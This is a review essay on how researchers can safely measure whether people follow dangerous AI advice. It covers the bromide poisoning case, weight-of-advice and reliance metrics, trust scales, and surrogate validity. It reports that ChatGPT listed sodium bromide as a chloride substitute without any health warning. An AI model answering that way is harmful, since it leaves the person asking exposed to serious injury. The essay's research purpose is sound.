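# Ethically measuring whether people would follow dangerous advice from AI

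## What is being measured and why it cannot be tested directly

People ask chatbots what to eat, whether a symptom needs a doctor, how to repair a computer and where to put their savings. Some of the answers would injure or financially ruin a person who followed them. Researchers in psychology, medicine and human–computer interaction study how often people would follow such advice. They cannot ethically give people harmful advice and record how many are hurt, so they look for safer tests that are similar enough to the real situation.

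*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), a report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, shows what the injury can look like. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the doctors held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre; the normal range ends at 7.3. As he recovered, over three weeks in hospital, he explained that after consulting ChatGPT he had spent three months using sodium bromide from the internet in place of table salt, which is sodium chloride. He had read about the harms of salt and noticed that all the literature concerned sodium, so, having studied nutrition in college, he decided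 to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride.

It is much less clear what ChatGPT told him. The man remembered reading there that bromide can take the place of chloride. His doctors never saw the conversation and could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. They suspected that the swap he read about was meant for another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked version 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Futurism's *Bro Moment* reports that the news site 404 Media asked ChatGPT a similar question and also got sodium bromide in a list of substitutes. Both replies answered a question about chemistry, so they do not establish that ChatGPT told the man to eat bromide. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* kept the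 uncertainty about the wording, but Live Science's later column *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap.

### From advice to injury

Advice from a chatbot leads to harm in several steps. A person receives the advice, believes it, forms an intention to act on it, acts, and comes to harm. The bromide patient went through every step, even if nobody can reconstruct the advice. Most people presumably stop earlier, and may doubt the answer or believe it but never act on it. Even people who act on the advice are not always harmed. Bromide does damage by building up over long exposure, so a man who had gone back to salt after a few days would probably have been fine.

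This makes it risky to infer one link from another, and people are most often tempted to infer action from belief. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot far above the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations, both for trustworthiness and for how convincing the advice was. Yet donations averaged £25.80 after the chatbot, £28.30 after a human and £30.40 after no advice, and differences of that size could easily be chance.

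ChatGPT mostly endorsed what participants already had in mind, and when it named a sum, its average was within a pound of the human advisers' average. Participants therefore had little distinctive advice to follow, so these results don't show that people ignore chatbots. But a researcher who had collected only the ratings would have wrongly predicted a difference in behaviour.

A questionnaire written specifically to measure trust in AI health advice does somewhat better. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) gave 385 people a description of a patient's symptoms and had them choose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and waiting, once before and once after reading an AI's advice. Among those who had disagreed with the AI at first, trust in the advice correlated with switching to it at 0.35,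 so trust accounts for about an eighth of the variation in who switched. The correlation for a general questionnaire on readiness to trust technology was 0.07. Kopka and colleagues treat switching as behaviour, as is normal in their field, but the patient was imaginary and nobody went to a hospital, so on the chain from advice to injury this kind of switch belongs with intention.

It matters which step between belief and harm a study examines. Trust questionnaires measure belief, and hypothetical scenarios measure intention. Laboratory tasks measure action, but with the harm removed. Case reports start with harm that has occurred and trace the steps that led to it.

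### The terms

*Dangerous advice* is a recommendation that would probably cause serious physical, financial, legal or security harm if someone carried it out. This definition ignores the adviser's intentions, so we can apply it to chatbots without deciding whether they have any. It also ignores disclaimers. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the bromide case, a spokesperson pointed to terms of use that warn against treating the output as a sole source of truth, but that warning does not make bromide less poisonous. The word "recommendation" is harder to apply, and the bromide case is borderline. A list of ions that can replace chloride is information, but it would be advice if given in reply to a question about what to eat. Without the chat log, nobody can tell which question the man asked.

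*Following advice* means doing what it recommends because it was recommended, rather than doing the same thing anyway. *Real-world uptake* is the share of people who, outside any study, act on a piece of advice they receive. This is the number regulators and chatbot developers would most like to have. Calculating it requires a count of everyone who received the advice, including those who ignored it, but a case report describes only one person who acted on it.

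*Trust* is an attitude towards the adviser. Researchers have used the word loosely. In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) reviewed 83 papers with experiments on trust and found that only 22 defined it, using 11 different definitions. They prefer to define trust as an attitude that the adviser will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Vulnerability is the harder condition to meet, because the person must have something to lose.

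*Overreliance* means accepting an AI's advice when the advice is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) use the term this way in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that it refers to an action, not a feeling. It only partly overlaps with following dangerous advice. Someone who accepts a wrong date for a battle has overrelied but is in no danger. Correct information can also be dangerous to act on, as with the chemically sound answer that the bromide patient's doctors got from ChatGPT. An overreliance rate from a factual quiz therefore can't be used to estimate, even roughly, how many people would poison themselves on an AI's advice.

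### Four people who are hard to classify

Under this definition, someone who would have done the same thing without the advice has not followed it, even if their actions match it, and there can be many such people. In Kopka and colleagues' study, 146 of the 385 participants initially disagreed with the AI. The other 239 (62%) had already chosen the option it went on to recommend, so the researchers excluded them from the analysis of switching. A simple count of agreement would have included most of them as followers of the advice. Researchers can correct for this by measuring a baseline, which is how often people take the same action without advice. A baseline works for groups but seldom shows whether a particular person followed the advice. For example, the bromide patient had the idea of cutting out chloride independently, and ChatGPT at most suggested the substitute, which the patient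 might soon have found through a search engine anyway.

A person can also follow advice while distrusting it. Vereschak and colleagues give the example of a patient who goes along with a doctor's treatment because there is no other option. A researcher who used only a trust questionnaire would put this patient among the people least likely to follow the advice. Another patient may believe in the treatment but not follow the advice because they cannot pay for it. With chatbots, the reason for following advice is often more trivial. People rely on them to save time or effort, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, and neither motive requires much trust in the answer.

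People who check advice before following it are harder to classify. Suppose someone reads that a chemical is a safe substitute for salt, looks it up, finds a web page that agrees and buys it. This counts as following because the recommendation led to the purchase, and if the advice was dangerous, the check did not reduce the danger. Whether it counts as overreliance depends on which of two definitions from Ibrahim and colleagues is used. Their general definition covers anyone who adopts a wrong output, with or without a check. But when they counted cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI-related harm, they defined overreliance as relying on a system without adequate verification, which might exclude this buyer. It is sensible to record checking separately, as Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend, for instance by logging whether users click through to sources.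 An experiment in which participants cannot look anything up also removes a safeguard that they have at home.

Some people follow only part of a chatbot's answer, so a study of dangerous advice needs to record whether they take the dangerous step and whether they follow any safeguard that came with it, such as a maximum dose or an instruction to ask a pharmacist. Skipping a safeguard can turn tolerable advice into dangerous advice. For tasks such as writing and coding, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the answer a person adopts, but this would be a poor guide for dangerous advice. If an answer gives five tips for eating less salt and one is a toxic substitute, a reader who adopts only the four harmless tips has followed most of the answer and is fine, while a reader who adopts only the substitute has followed a fifth of it and may end up in hospital.

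### Realism against safety

No ethics committee would approve a faithful test of the bromide advice, in which a chatbot would recommend sodium bromide to people who want to give up salt and researchers would let them buy it and wait to see whether they took it. The researchers could replace the bromide with something harmless, but participants who were told this would no longer have a reason to hesitate. They could instead ask people to imagine the situation, but then nobody would have to decide whether to take anything. Both changes make the study safer but leave participants with less at stake, and making it more realistic again would bring it closer to causing the harm it is about.

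Risk is part of what the researchers are trying to observe. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue that trust cannot exist without risk, meaning that the person has to see an outcome as both undesirable and possible. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) requires that participants in experiments know about the risk and be free to decide whether to rely on the machine. Participants who risk nothing can accept the machine's advice without trusting it.

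Most experiments fall well short of this. Vereschak and colleagues looked at outcomes in 65 quantitative studies, of which 20 put something real at stake, usually a small bonus or a few seconds' wait after a wrong answer. Game points, simulated car crashes and injuries to imaginary teammates were far more common. Participants also know that researchers are not allowed to hurt them. Those in one simulated emergency evacuation rated the scene's credibility at 1.5 out of 7.

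A safe test may not give an upper limit on how often people would follow dangerous advice. It would do so if people accepted more bad advice when they had nothing to lose, but *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that they do. Its 52 participants diagnosed a made-up disease in computer-generated creatures, with help from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. One group read that the disease was mild and could earn a £1.50 bonus. The other read that it was life-threatening and could lose a £4.50 bonus. The group with more at stake took longer over its decisions and accepted more of the wrong diagnoses. The study was small, and the two groups gave the task the same median rating for importance, so it is hard to say how far the stakes really rose. Even so, the result is enough that anyone who treats a safe test as an upper limit would have to prove that it is one.

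The available methods balance realism and safety differently. Researchers can describe a situation and ask people what they would do, which endangers nobody but measures only intention. They can give participants a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one in relevant ways and watch whether they follow bad advice. In a sandbox, such as a dummy computer or bank account, participants carry out the real actions without causing damage. A staged or virtual emergency is meant to make people feel in danger while they are safe. Researchers can also deceive participants into believing for a while that the stakes or the adviser are real, but must then correct the false belief in a debriefing. Outside the laboratory, researchers can follow up with people who chose to ask a chatbot for advice and find out what they did with it. This comes closest to measuring real-world uptake but gives researchers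 the least control over the advice.

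## How researchers count advice as followed

With any of these methods, researchers need a rule for deciding when a participant has followed the advice. Many of these rules come from an experiment that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A participant (the judge) answers a question, sees someone else's answer (the advice) and then answers again. The first answer records what the participant thought beforehand, so researchers can attribute a change to the advice, at least roughly.

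In a typical experiment of this kind, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019, *Algorithm appreciation*) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds, and let them guess again. The advice was good, since the person weighed 164 pounds. An accurate final guess won entry to a raffle for a $10 bonus.

### Weight of advice

For numerical answers like these, researchers usually calculate the *weight of advice*, which is how far the participant moved as a share of the distance to the advice:

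weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose someone guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 152. They moved 9 of the 20 pounds between their guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 9/20, or 0.45. It would be 0 if they had stayed at 143 and 1 if they had adopted 163.

The formula gives odd results for some people. Someone whose first guess was 163 has no weight of advice, because the calculation divides by zero. Someone who goes from 162 to 165 gets a weight of 3, despite moving only three pounds. Someone who reacts against the advice and goes from 143 to 140 gets −0.15. Logg and colleagues followed the usual practice of raising negative values to 0 and lowering values above 1 to 1. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, point out that this treats people who moved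 away from the advice as if they had ignored it, which raises the average. In a study of dangerous advice, this would hide whether a bad recommendation had made some people wary, which researchers would want to know.

Averages cause a bigger problem, because two groups can have the same average when only one of them is harmed. Suppose that people who would normally take 1 gram of a supplement a day read a chatbot's advice to take 5, and that anything above 3 grams is poisonous. If everyone moves 39% of the way toward the advice, they all take 2.56 grams and nobody is poisoned. If 39% of them follow the advice fully and the rest ignore it, 39% are poisoned. The mean weight of advice is 0.39 in both cases.

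Real data are a mixture of the two patterns. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed several experiments, including Logg and colleagues' data, and found three clusters of people: those who declined the advice, those who adopted it and those who compromised. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues sorted more than 100,000 judgements from 49 studies in the same way in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but the studies differed a lot, and in some, people declined the advice more often than they compromised. Researchers who want to know how many people would take a poisonous dose therefore have to count them, because they can't get that number from the mean.

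### How much people discount advice

Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved their answers, on average, 39% of the way towards the advice. The true figure may be a little lower, because the pattern of results suggested that some studies that found smaller shifts were never published.

Psychologists call this tendency egocentric discounting and mostly regard it as a mistake. If two people make independent guesses of similar quality, the average is usually closer to the truth than either guess, so a judge who knows nothing else should move about 50% of the way towards the adviser's guess. Ignorance about the adviser doesn't fully explain why people move less, because participants in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* still favoured their own judgement after the researchers told them how they and the adviser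 compared. When the advice is dangerous, the right weight is 0, so the same tendency protects people.

It protects them less in some situations than in others. In Bailey and colleagues' analysis, people moved 48% of the way towards the advice when researchers had presented the adviser as good, for example as an expert, 37% when the description was neutral and 32% when the adviser sounded poor. Advisers who sounded poor therefore kept most of the influence of those with a neutral description. The actual accuracy of the advice had no effect of its own, although only about a third of the results came with enough information to check this. When the description was neutral, people moved 35% of the way on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on uncertain ones, such as the future price of a share. Questions about savings and symptoms are often closer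 to the uncertain kind.

These figures come from research that Bailey and colleagues collected up to February 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Nearly all of it concerned harmless estimates, and the team left out choices between distinct options. The figures therefore don't show that 39% of people, or any other percentage, would follow a chatbot's dangerous advice.

### Aversion to algorithms, and appreciation of them

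People may also weigh advice differently because a machine produced it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had 361 people play an admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw how far off each one was. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, and across five such experiments this held even for people who had seen the model outperform a human. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake.

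This reluctance is called *algorithm aversion*. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had not seen the model at work chose it more often than they chose a human forecaster, although other researchers often cite the paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. In their own experiment on guessing weights, they told some participants that the 163 pounds came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The mean weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. They named this *algorithm appreciation*. It weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters relied on algorithms less than lay people did.

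Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and their co-authors tried to reconcile the two findings in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) by pooling 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for an answer tailored to them. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for fraud detection, for example, and resist it for medical diagnosis.

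All these studies measure a preference between a machine and a human, so they are weak evidence that people are fairly safe from a chatbot's medical advice. Someone who prefers a doctor can still do what a chatbot recommends at two in the morning, when there is no doctor to ask. The evidence is also old for its subject, as the articles in Qin and Lu's analysis date from 2000 to 2022. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a small average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations, across two decades of experiments on consumers. They argue that resistance to AI is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

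If people abandon an algorithm after watching it fail, as Dietvorst and colleagues found, participants who have just seen a chatbot make mistakes may be more likely to resist its dangerous advice than users who have had months of good answers from it. Researchers designing a test have to decide which of these experiences to reproduce.

### When the answer is yes or no

Much dangerous advice involves a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to read out a password to a caller. Weight of advice doesn't help with such choices, so researchers count cases instead. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the simplest counts, the *agreement rate* and the *switching rate*. The agreement rate is how often the final choice matches the AI's, and the switching rate is how often people who disagreed at first switched to the AI's choice.

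Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right, so Schemmer and colleagues proposed two more, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who were wrong at first switch to the correct answer after getting correct advice. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people who were right at first stay right after getting wrong advice. A perfect user would score 100% on both, while someone who always follows the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

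Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, applied these measures to 223 dermatologists, who had 15 years of experience on average. Each judged 24 images of skin lesions by placing a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant", saw where an AI had placed it, and could then adjust their own answer. The simulated AI misclassified 5 of the 24 lesions, and the dermatologists knew it was right about 80% of the time. Küper and colleagues published the count for every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, so readers can calculate all four measures from the same 5,352 judgements.

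| Measure | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI, out of all answers | 3,611 of 5,352 (67%) |
| Switching rate | Changes to the AI's answer, out of initial disagreements | 221 of 1,953 (11%) |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong answers put right, out of wrong first answers that met correct advice | 139 of 1,384 (10%) |
| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept, out of right first answers that met wrong advice | 487 of 569 (86%) |

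Agreement alone overstates how often the dermatologists followed the AI's advice, because in 3,390 of the 3,611 cases of agreement they had given the same answer before they saw the AI's. When they disagreed with the AI, they nearly always kept their own answer, and the advice raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point.

In 569 cases, the dermatologist had the right answer before the AI gave wrong advice, and in 82 of them (14%) the dermatologist switched to a wrong answer. Those 82 cases matter most for dangerous advice. The AI gave wrong advice 1,115 times in total, and the dermatologists finished with a wrong answer in 625 of those cases (56%). A researcher could report 56% as the rate of overreliance, since the final answers match the bad advice, but in 543 of the 625 cases the dermatologist had already been wrong. The 82 cases in which the advice seems to have misled the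 dermatologist are only 7% of the 1,115. The same experiment can therefore yield an overreliance rate of 56%, 14% or 7%, and readers can't compare the rate with other results unless they know what the researchers divided by.

The results also depend on how answers are marked. Küper and colleagues counted a slider in the middle of the scale as wrong, whatever the lesion was. A dermatologist who moved from the right answer to undecided was therefore counted as switching to a wrong answer, while one who moved from the wrong answer to undecided was still counted as wrong. This may partly explain why the dermatologists appear to have given up right answers (14%) more readily than wrong ones (10%), even though by weight of advice they moved slightly further towards correct advice. The totals also combine two kinds of mistake that are not equally dangerous, since calling a harmless mole malignant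 may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but calling a melanoma benign can be fatal.

The public may not resist bad advice as well as these doctors did. In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, lay people sorted pictures by art period with an AI's help. They followed correct advice more often than the dermatologists did and resisted wrong advice less often. A difference in expertise could explain this, though the stakes and the subject also differed. Among the dermatologists, those with more experience were harder to mislead.

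### Subtracting what people would have done anyway

All of these measures except the agreement rate require participants to answer once before they see the advice. This may change the result, because people may be reluctant to give up an answer they have just committed to. Most people who ask a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together have not written down a guess first. Even so, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants decide before seeing the advice and again afterward.

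Researchers can instead use a control group, randomly assigning people to receive the advice or not and having everyone make the decision once. Suppose 30 of 100 people who get the advice choose the dangerous option, compared with 10 of 100 who don't get it. About 10 in 100 people would have chosen that option anyway, so the advice raised the share by 20 percentage points.

That is the right number for estimating how much extra harm the advice would do if everyone received it. Researchers sometimes want to know instead how persuasive the advice was to people who would otherwise have chosen the safe option. The advised group had about 90 such people, because 10 would have chosen the dangerous option anyway. If the advice changed the choices of 20 of those 90, it persuaded about 22% of them.

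The last step assumes that the advice made nobody safer, but a reckless suggestion from a chatbot could alarm someone who had been about to take the same risk. If 5 of the 10 people who would have made the dangerous choice backed out because of the advice, then 25 of the other 90, or 28%, must have switched to the dangerous choice to bring the total to 30. If all 10 backed out, then 30 of the 90 switched, or 33%. The data fit all of these possibilities, so 22% is the lowest estimate. The net effect is 20 points in every case.

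With only 100 people in each group, chance adds more uncertainty, and a 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 9 to 31 percentage points. Dangerous choices are often much rarer than in this example, and detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes thousands of participants.

Researchers also have to decide what the control group gets instead of the dangerous advice. If the group gets correct advice from the same chatbot, its members may become safer than they would have been alone, so the comparison mixes the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. If the group gets no advice and cannot look anything up, the baseline may not resemble ordinary life, where people without a chatbot would use a search engine or ask a relative. When the question is how much a dangerous answer adds to the risks people already run, the control group should have whatever its members would normally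 use.

A first answer gives some indication of which of the 30 people followed the advice, which a control group cannot do. Researchers who need both kinds of information could also have the control group answer twice, with no advice in between, to see how many people change their minds on a second look. Such changes were probably rare among the dermatologists, who switched in only 9 of the 3,399 cases where the AI had agreed with their first answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

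### Why trust questionnaires measure something else

Trust questionnaires cost less than any of these methods, and a good one measures how people feel about an adviser. One of the more careful ones is the TAIGHA scale for AI health advice, which Kopka and colleagues published in July 2026. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to draft 60 statements, then used software to remove redundant or unstable ones, which left 28. Ten experts rated the relevance of each, and the researchers used those ratings to cut the list to ten. Thirty lay people then checked that the wording was clear.

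Five of the ten statements measure trust, such as "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice", and five measure distrust, such as "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks". Respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 5. Kopka and colleagues keep the two scores separate because a reassuring answer might raise trust without removing a person's worries. Studies that are short of time can use a version with four statements.

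The participants in Kopka and colleagues' symptom experiment filled in the scale after making their second choice. The scale worked well as a questionnaire. Answers to the statements within each half were highly consistent, and the trust score correlated at 0.67 with an established survey of trust in automation but only weakly with unrelated matters such as how smoothly the text read.

The test against behaviour was much weaker, because the only behaviour measured was whether participants changed their answer about an imaginary patient. The distrust score correlated with switching at just −0.19. The trust score correlated at 0.35, compared with 0.24 for the older survey, but with only 146 participants, the margins of error overlap so much that the difference might be due to chance. Participants also rated their trust after deciding, so some may have reported trusting the advice because they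 had just taken it. Kopka and colleagues did not set out to make the advice dangerous, so the result does not show whether people who score high on trust are the ones who would follow harmful advice.

The dermatologists also filled in a trust questionnaire. Those who trusted the AI more followed it more, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but the questionnaire would have been a poor way to identify the ones the AI misled. The test statistics that Küper and colleagues give imply that trust explained about 6% of the variation in relative AI reliance. They report 24.1%, but 0.24 appears to be the correlation before squaring.

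People's attitudes towards AI advice can differ from what they do with it. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a summary of a meta-analysis, people who only evaluate advice rate a human's and an AI's about equally, but people who must decide whether to accept it prefer the human's. Qin and Lu's analysis also found that appreciation of AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. Similarly, people in the malaria-charity experiment rated the chatbot's advice higher but gave no more after it.

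A questionnaire can still help explain a result, for instance by showing whether people who rejected a warning distrusted it or found it inconvenient. Kopka and colleagues advise researchers to measure actual behaviour alongside trust whenever they can. They also want the scale tested on patients who receive AI advice and act on it in real care.

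## What it takes for a safe test to predict real behaviour

Even a careful count of how many participants follow the advice describes only the people in that study. To draw conclusions about people using a chatbot at home, researchers need a test with *predictive validity*, meaning that its results match behaviour in the situation it stands for. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, describes this property as whether a score predicts performance in real-world deployment. A test can have predictive validity for one purpose but not for another.

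### Level, ranking and effect

Researchers may want a test to predict three things. The *level* is the share of people who would follow the advice. The *ranking* orders pieces of advice or groups of people by risk. The *effect* is how much a change, such as adding a warning, alters what people do.

Suppose that 40% of participants in a hypothetical scenario say they would follow some bad advice, and that a warning cuts this to 20%. Suppose also that in ordinary life, 10% of people follow the same advice without the warning and 5% follow it with the warning. The scenario overstates the share of people who follow the advice by a factor of four, but a developer could still use it to learn whether the warning helps, because the warning halves that share in both settings.

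The developer could still go wrong by carrying over the reduction in percentage points instead of the proportional reduction. The warning stops 20 in every 100 people from following the advice in the scenario, but only 5 in every 100 in real life. If 10,000 people receive the advice, the warning stops 500 of them from following it, but a developer who applied the scenario's 20-point reduction would expect it to stop 2,000.

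A test can rank types of advice correctly even when its errors are larger. Suppose 40% of participants follow bad advice about supplements and 30% follow bad advice about investments, while the real figures are 4% and 1%. The test greatly overstates both rates and the gap between them, but a company that wanted to start with the advice people follow most would still start with supplements. However, a test that ranks advice well may be poor at identifying the users most at risk.

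How accurately a test has to predict real behaviour depends on the purpose of the study. A regulator deciding whether a problem is big enough to act on needs to know how many people would follow the dangerous advice, but a developer choosing between two wordings of a warning only needs to know which works better.

### The missing yardstick

Researchers can check a test against real behaviour when that behaviour is safe to watch. For example, they can compare answers to vignettes with what people later do, or an evacuation in virtual reality with one in a physical building. It would be unethical to test directly whether people follow gravely dangerous advice, so researchers have no true rate to compare with.

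Research on AI systems themselves has a similar gap. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) does not address whether evaluations agree with a validated standard, because none exists for properties like situational awareness. Tests of dangerous advice would at least have a clear standard, which is whether the person took the bromide or read out the password.

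Researchers can instead check the test against real behaviour on milder advice and extrapolate. Suppose four times as many people say they would follow advice that would cost them £20 as actually follow it. If 20% of participants say they would take a risky dose, the same correction gives an estimate of 5%. This assumes that the factor of four also holds for advice that could put people in hospital. But fear may hold people back much more when they have the pills in front of them than when they are filling in a form, in which case the true figure might be 1%.

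The error could also go the other way, because people can only respond to danger they notice. The bromide patient presumably did not expect to be poisoned, so the severity of the outcome gave him no reason to stop. Participants who learn from a consent form that the study concerns harmful advice have a reason to hesitate that he lacked. For advice whose danger goes unnoticed, a mild recommendation with a hidden drawback may be a better stand-in than a grave one whose danger is obvious.

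Even if researchers could measure how often people follow milder advice in real life, they would have to guess how the trend continues for more dangerous advice. Suppose 20% of people follow advice that wastes an afternoon and 10% follow advice that costs them £50, and treat a stay in hospital as one more equal step in severity. If the rate falls in a straight line, nobody follows the hospital advice. If it halves at each step, 5% do. If the remaining 10% are people who never check anything, it stays at 10%. The data on milder advice fit all three patterns, so out of a million people given the hospital advice, anywhere from none to 100,000 might follow it. Johnson's participants accepted more wrong diagnoses when they had more to lose, which is a reason to doubt that the rate always falls with severity. Researchers can get some idea of how the rate varies with the stakes by following up with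 real users, although those users choose what to ask.

### What medicine learned from surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have studied a version of this problem for decades. A trial that waits for patients to have strokes or die takes years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, define such a *surrogate endpoint* as a substitute for directly measuring how a patient feels, functions or survives. Accepting bad advice in a safe test is much the same kind of surrogate, because the outcome that matters is whether people follow the advice at home.

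In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate. Ideally, the treatment's whole effect on the final outcome passes through the surrogate, so if researchers know a patient's blood pressure, they can predict the outcome equally well without knowing which drug the patient took. Few surrogates meet this standard, and later researchers have mostly looked for two associations. Patients who do better on the surrogate must also do better on the final outcome, and treatments that improve the surrogate more must also improve the final outcome more. Researchers can check the first association in a single study, but to check the second they need several randomised trials that measured both outcomes.

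Even when a measure predicts patients' outcomes, a treatment's effect on that measure may not predict its effect on those outcomes. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no detectable cancer in the tissue that surgeons removed after drug treatment had less than half the rate of relapse or death of other patients. Yet the treatments' effects on how often patients had this response explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on relapse and death. Survival without relapse was a much better surrogate for overall survival in eight trials of another kind of breast cancer treatment, where treatments' effects on survival without relapse explained 85% of the variation in their effects on overall survival.

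The same thing can happen with advice. Suppose 100 people read bad advice in a scenario. Forty say they would follow it, and 10 of those 40 really would, while none of the other 60 would. Their answers therefore help predict who would follow the advice. Suppose a warning then changes the answers of 20 of the 30 people who said yes but would never have acted. The share who say they would follow the advice drops from 40% to 20%, but the share who really would stays at 10%. A warning that halved the real share could produce the same answers, so researchers could not tell from the scenario whether the warning worked.

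A treatment can even improve the surrogate and make the final outcome worse, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death. When researchers compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in heart attack survivors, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died over an average of about ten months, against 26 of 743 on the placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

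Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three ways the paradox can arise, each with a counterpart in tests of advice. First, a treatment may affect the final outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. For instance, a warning might make people reject a bad answer in a test but lead them, at home, to trust every answer that comes without one. Second, something else may influence both outcomes. Impulsive people, for example, might be more likely both to say yes in a scenario and to act in life, and changing what they say would not make them less impulsive. Third, the treatment may improve the surrogate in some people and affect the final outcome in others, as with the warning that only reached people who would never have acted.

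A surrogate measure can also stop predicting the real outcome. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time before a tumour grows again was once an excellent surrogate for survival. In ten trials, treatments' effects on this time explained 98% of the variation in their effects on survival. Buyse and colleagues report that this fell to 46% in a later analysis of 22 trials, and they suggest that the growing choice of treatments after the tumour returns may weaken such links. Chatbots and their users change much faster than cancer care, so a test validated when people were new to chatbots may not predict what they do after years of mostly good answers.

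By medicine's standards, it is only half a validation to show that people who accept bad advice in a test are also more likely to act on it in real life. Researchers would also have to try several changes, such as different warnings, links to sources or a delay before the answer appears, both in the test and in real life, using advice mild enough to do this ethically. With enough of these paired results, they could estimate what Manyara and colleagues call the *surrogate threshold effect*, which here would be the smallest reduction in following that a warning must produce in the test to reliably predict a reduction in real life.

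Even in medicine, where researchers can eventually check surrogate measures against deaths, few surrogates predict the real outcome well. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of cancer trials in which 52% of surrogates had a low correlation (0.7 or less) with treatments' effects on survival, and only 23% had a high one (0.85 or more).

### How laboratory effects compare with effects outside

Psychologists have often compared laboratory and field results for harmless behaviour. In *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999) compared effects from the two settings for 38 topics, including aggression, helping and memory. They found a correlation of 0.73 and concluded that laboratories had mostly produced truths rather than trivialities.

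Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. The overall correlation was almost the same, at 0.71, but it varied widely between subfields. It was 0.89 in industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, and 0.53 in social psychology. Without industrial and organisational psychology, the overall correlation fell to 0.55. In 30 of 215 cases (14%), the effect went in opposite directions in the laboratory and the field, and 21 of those 30 were in social psychology.

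Small laboratory effects were the least dependable. Mitchell found that 23% of them changed direction in the field, compared with 3% of large ones. If a warning makes only a slight difference in the laboratory, a developer should not be confident that it will help at all in real use. There is also little reason to expect the high correlation between laboratory and field results found in research on work, since taking advice from a chatbot is probably closer to the behaviour studied in social and consumer psychology.

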